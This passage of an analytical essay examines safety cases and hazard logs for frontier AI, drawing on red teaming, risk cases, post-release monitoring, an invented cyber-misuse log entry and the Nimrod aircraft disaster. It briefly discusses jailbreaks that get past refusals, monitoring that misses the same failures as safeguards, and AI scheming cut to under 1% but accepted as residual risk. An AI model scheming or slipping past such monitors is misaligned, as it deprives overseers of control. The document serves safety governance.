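A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that the log is complete if the team was likely to find a missing hazard. To use invented figures, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the log is missing a serious hazard, and a team then searches and finds nothing. If the team would find such a hazard 80% of the time, the probability that one is missing falls to about 17%. If the team would find it only 10% of the time, the probability barely changes, falling to about 47%. Both teams could submit the same one-page report, so the reviewer may not be able to tell from the report how much the search should change their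 estimate.

The people searching for hazards need more than capability, because they may prefer not to find any. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to test a model on tasks it performs badly. Similarly, staff who want a launch to go ahead have a reason to end a hazard workshop early.

Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors". For an inability argument, they therefore ask only that the red team be sufficiently competitive with malicious users, and with the AI system itself, at finding ways to cause harm. To argue this, a developer has to identify the likely attackers and estimate their resources and motivation. The developer would also test how well the model plans, in case it could devise a strategy that the red team had not considered. A margin of safety also helps, because if the model fails at much easier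 versions of a dangerous task, a strategy that the red team missed is less likely to enable it to do the full task.

This standard suits misuse, because an attack that no attacker can think of poses little danger. It doesn't suit accidents, which can happen without anyone having thought of them. A team that plans attacks better than any terrorist may not be especially good at noticing hazards such as a misleading dashboard.

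### Risk cases

Clymer and colleagues also propose that outside experts look for what a safety case has missed by writing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that safety arguments often omit important considerations and that evaluators may not notice. Regulators would read the risk case beside the developer's safety case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'".

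The two sides would ideally exchange several rounds of argument and meet in person. Clymer and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where outside experts deliberate, members of the public can often take part, and there is a formal vote. They want risk cases to get at least as much expert effort as safety cases, so they suggest that regulators fund capable red-teaming organisations.

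Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. The term comes from Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that he had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

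In military aviation, the ministry seems to have rejected the name "risk case" and the proposed change of ownership but accepted the call for new requirements. The review had called for a single, concise risk case for each type of aircraft, maintained throughout its life. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates British military flying, and the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* describes what became of the idea there. In 2009 the Defence Secretary promised regulations on "platform risk cases". The regulations that followed were about "air system safety cases", and the panel marked the recommendation as completed. The review had also wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but the MAA audits the documents and does not own them.

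Feakins and colleagues are right that the original risk case was different. It was to be the project's own safety document under a new name, with no opposing document from outside experts. This weakens the precedent that Clymer and colleagues cite, but it also weakens the objection, because a decision not to replace safety cases has little bearing on whether to add a second document. Feakins and colleagues also complain that the proposal gives too little detail, which seems fair, since Clymer and colleagues do not say how much access the outside experts would have to the model or to the developer's hazard log.

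If outside experts start from the developer's log, they may miss the hazards it omits. If they compile their own list first, the overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the developer lists 20 hazards, the outside experts list 15, and 12 appear on both lists. If the searches are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. The two lists contain 23 different hazards, so about two are missing. The real number is probably higher, because experts who have read the same papers tend to miss the same hazards. Still, a small overlap would be a clear sign that neither list is close to complete.

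### Which hazards a complete list would contain

A list of hazards can be complete only in relation to a goal, and the goal for frontier AI is unsettled. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues summarise for AISI the paper *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025). The open problems they list in the summary include how to specify a safety case's top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in the arguments, and how far arguments and evaluations generalise. Feakins and colleagues cite the 2025 paper when they write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

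For anyone reviewing C1.X, whether the hazard log is complete depends on the top-level claim. A log with no entry for sycophancy may be complete if the claim is that the system will not cause 1,000 deaths, but it has a gap if the claim is that the system will not seriously harm its users. A developer could therefore make an incomplete list complete by narrowing the claim, without finding any new hazards.

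## Keeping the list up to date

A hazard log that is complete when a developer releases a model can be out of date a week later. Users find new ways around the model's refusals, other companies connect it to new tools, and the developer may keep training it. The AI proposals all deal with such changes, but only for the safety case as a whole, not for individual log entries.

### What triggers an update

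Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that the developer begins during design and revises after release. Its scope states which changes it already covers and which would require an updated version, such as wider access or further fine-tuning. The scope can also include an expiry date, for instance after two years. Their example makes one allowance for a year of better prompting and software and another for additional training. The training allowance is measured against 10% of the hypothetical model's pre-training compute, which is 10²⁵ of 10²⁶ operations.

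The developer also tracks indicators for particular claims. For example, if the safety case estimates how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer measures the actual rate after release. Updates can happen on a schedule or after events such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards).

Buhl and colleagues don't say how far an indicator can move before it triggers an update. Suppose the safety case claims a 99% refusal rate and staff check 10,000 harmful requests a week. They should expect about 100 failures a week. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so a trigger set at 130 would rarely go off by chance. In practice, a successful jailbreak spreads among users, so failures come in bursts. Staff can also count only the failures they notice, so a steady count may mean that the safeguards work or that the monitoring misses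 the same requests as the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues give more of this work to outsiders. They want auditors, possibly third parties, to check continuously whether the safety case still holds, and certificates to be revoked immediately if new evidence invalidates it. Extending the deployment window would require a reassessment. This is stricter than asking the developer to revise its own document, because someone else can withdraw approval. However, it requires a regulator or industry body to issue the certificates.

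A hazard log would make both schemes easier to run. If each entry lists the indicators and controls it depends on, staff who learn of a new jailbreak can look up every hazard they were relying on refusals to control.

### Attacks nobody has seen before

In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim about novel attacks is C2.2. Three kinds of evidence about what happens after release support it:

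- **E2.1, monitoring.** The developer watches the system, its downstream use and the wider threat landscape, with help from specialists, government authorities and groups that share information about attacks.
- **E2.2, a revision protocol.** A policy document attached to the safety case sets out how the developer will update it when the threats change.
- **E2.3, an emergency protocol.** This describes how the developer would promptly take the system offline if the safety case were failing.

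The template also lists two defeaters. Harm could occur faster than the developer can notice and respond, especially when others run an open-source model (D2.1). Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market (D2.2). Goemans and colleagues leave the remedies for both to a fuller safety case.

If the monitoring staff need ten days to recognise a new kind of attack and two more to take the model offline, they could interrupt an attack that takes three weeks, but not one that takes three days. The emergency protocol won't work if the developer has published the weights, because other people have copies. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect safety cases for open-source systems to need more foresight.

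As Feakins and colleagues point out, the template has no argument connecting this evidence to C2.2. That argument would have to show that monitoring will detect a novel attack before it causes unacceptable harm, and that the developer will then act. D2.1 challenges the first point and D2.2 the second. Without good answers to both, the evidence shows only that the developer has a plan for limiting the damage, which is a weaker claim than C2.2.

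Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to novel cyberattacks and that it was speculative whether future ones would. That record covers much weaker models than those of 2026, so a developer can't use it to support C2.2 today.

### A worked entry

The template's main example concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who attacks critical national infrastructure with the model's help. The next level up, a "cybersecurity apprentice", has one to three years of professional experience. The developer tests the model separately on discovering vulnerabilities and on exploiting them.

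The table shows an invented log entry and scores for this risk before and after the developer tests a more capable model.

| Field | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | H-12 | H-12, with the change recorded in the log's journal |
| Description | The model has some skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | The model is skilled at finding flaws and has some skill at exploiting them |
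| Cause | A non-expert uses the model to break into a water company's control system and cuts off the supply | Unchanged |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Unchanged |
| Likelihood | Improbable, because the model adds too little skill | Remote, provided that the new controls work |
| Controls | In place: monitoring for misuse | In place: monitoring, identity checks, a classifier that blocks requests about infrastructure software. Planned: a direct line for warning utilities |
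| Evidence | Discovery: 7 of 40 tasks (apprentices: 12). Exploitation: 4 of 40 (apprentices: 10) | Discovery: 19 of 40. Exploitation: 8 of 40. Red team's report on the classifier |
| Owner | Monitoring: head of security | Monitoring and classifier: head of security. Identity checks: head of product. Warning line: head of policy |
| Status | Closed, with a review for each new model | Reopened until the warning line works |
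| Residual risk | Attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did | Someone with a stolen account may find a flaw before staff notice. The chief executive accepts this for three months, with reasons |

The new model's discovery score is above the apprentices' score, so C7.1 (the claim about the test result) and C4.1 (the claim that the model stays below the threshold for discovery) are both false for this model. C3.1, the claim that the model can't raise the non-expert to a higher level, may still hold, depending on how one reads the template. Goemans and colleagues call the tests adequate if failing "either" set implies no concern. On that reading, C3.1 would hold because the model scored poorly on exploitation. But they also describe the risk as help with discovering *or* exploiting vulnerabilities, and on that reading help with discovery alone would make C3.1 false. The second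 reading seems safer, since somebody who has found a flaw may be able to exploit it with existing tools or pay someone who can.

If C3.1 needs to be reassessed, so do the claims that depend on it: C2.1 on conventional attacks, C1.1 on cyber risk and the objective of the whole safety case. C3.x, on the selection of risk models, also needs to be reassessed if the developer tested only the easiest attacks.

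The model's score for discovering flaws is already above the threshold, so the developer no longer has to worry that its testers missed a dangerous result by underestimating that ability. It still has to rule out a similar error for exploitation, where it may want to rely on the model's low score.

A high score doesn't prove that a data analyst could attack a water company. The developer could test this by having non-experts attempt realistic tasks with and without the model. Until the results are in, though, C3.1 is no longer supported.

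The classifier and identity checks can't restore C3.1 either, because an inability argument has to hold even without safeguards. They support a control argument instead, namely that attackers can't cause the harm while these measures are in place. The developer can keep entry H-12, but it has to rewrite the part of the safety case that depends on it.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that, within a company, one team write the safety case, a separate internal team review and approve it, and senior management decide what to do. In the example, the chief executive accepts the residual risk. A chief executive can delay a launch but also has the strongest commercial reasons not to.

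Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 cases in a million comparable tasks. Before accepting that risk, the risk owner would need to know how closely the tests resemble real use and how much damage one case could do.

### Decisions made during development

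H-12 would be more useful if the developer opened it before training the model. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI proposals focus on whether a finished system is safe to deploy and neglect the choices that made it safe or dangerous. In aerospace, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For AI, such decisions might include changing the training data to limit dangerous knowledge, or considering whether a new architecture would make a model's reasoning harder to follow before adopting it.

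The objection applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. Clymer and colleagues explicitly focus on deployment, though they say developers could adapt their framework to training decisions. The cyber template is also for deployment decisions. Buhl and colleagues, however, recommend sketching the argument during development, using the sketch to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and keeping records for the final safety case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it brief.

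The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate much of a wing's behaviour before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on tests. But if the log includes an entry like H-12 from the start, developers can consider removing working attack code from the training data before they train the model. If they first consider this after training, they may need another expensive training run.

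The GSN example by Feakins and colleagues applies this approach by separating controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It is only an illustration, with evidence taken from published research on various systems, and its notation allows for goals and evidence that a developer has yet to fill in. A hazard log could use the same three stages to show when each control must be working.

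### What existing registers and reports leave out

Feakins and colleagues note that a hazard log can link to a tracking system that assigns actions for each unacceptable hazard. They consider system cards, which outline potential risks and how the developer mitigated them, a good start towards a log. These outlines roughly cover a log's description and controls fields, and evaluation results can fill the evidence field. However, they do not show who owns each control, which measures are only planned, or which hazards remain open.

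*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes that AI companies publish the evidence about their current and near-future catastrophic risks. A report would cover incidents, compliance with the company's own commitments, employees' views, and cases where the evidence can't rule out a risk. These last cases resemble open entries in a hazard log, though Greenblatt doesn't ask that each have a named owner.

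Anthropic's first risk report has a section for each catastrophic risk it considers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety framework, argues that some risks are conspicuously missing. It proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section to explain each omission, sometimes in only a sentence or two. The justifications in closed hazard log entries would serve this purpose under the UK Ministry of Defence procedure.

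The two closest existing registers each lack something a log needs. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes a "Hazard Log", but readers have to match its harms with safeguards listed elsewhere in the system card. NVIDIA can use incident databases to add hazards to its repository after a release, but it drew up its list for frontier models separately.

### The Nimrod hazard log

A hazard log can fail even if it has all the right fields. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The government published the independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

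RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, as H73. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups.

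Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and wrongly categorised H73 as "Tolerable". BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

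H73 was already on the list, so a more complete list would not have solved this problem. An auditor could have found the unfinished work by counting the open entries, but only until the project team changed the status to "Tolerable". After that, the auditor would have had to read the reasoning behind the change.

The review also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. AI developers could make the same mistake if earlier models have caused no catastrophe. The assumption would be even less justified for AI, since a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

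Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said the military's approach had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The Nimrod's crews and engineers had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Some safety cases were kept in databases that front-line staff couldn't easily use. Haddon-Cave recommended that each type of aircraft have a single risk register, and that operators and maintainers play a major role in keeping the documents current. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the staff who review flagged conversations, since they are likely to see new kinds of misuse early.

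Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. This is a drawback of logging hazards of every scale, and a severity field reduces it only if reviewers use the field to decide what to read first.

The speech also includes a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that some safety cases claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply refer the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward. If the developer in the worked example did this, a reader of the safety case would not learn that C3.1 depended on a disputed reading of "either".

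### Whether safety cases encourage paper safety

Greenblatt expects AI companies to write bad safety cases. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would distort their thinking and make them less likely to look for evidence of danger. The company would also want to look as good as possible, and probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case. He therefore prefers risk reports that present the strongest evidence on both sides and are reviewed by outsiders with no conflict of interest.

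Greenblatt considers the objection that risk reports let developers off too lightly. If the evidence is sparse, a reader of a safety case would conclude that the company can't show its model is safe, whereas a reader of a risk report may conclude that nobody has shown it is dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would be enough to provoke strong action. He suggests including a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

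Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism resembles their complaint about how AI researchers have used the method. Their reply addresses the suggestion that safety cases are an alternative to gathering evidence, but not Greenblatt's prediction about how companies will behave. The Nimrod case supports his prediction. British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, yet the people responsible for the Nimrod's treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

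Gathering evidence would not have been enough either, since the review faulted both the project team and QinetiQ for not reading BAE Systems' reports properly. Developers could use a hazard log with either approach, because an open entry doesn't assert that the system is safe. They could also update it between releases, whereas safety cases will probably be tied to new models, as a commenter on Greenblatt's post points out. But an open entry for a catastrophic hazard protects people only if it can delay a release, and Greenblatt's main doubt is whether AI companies would allow that.
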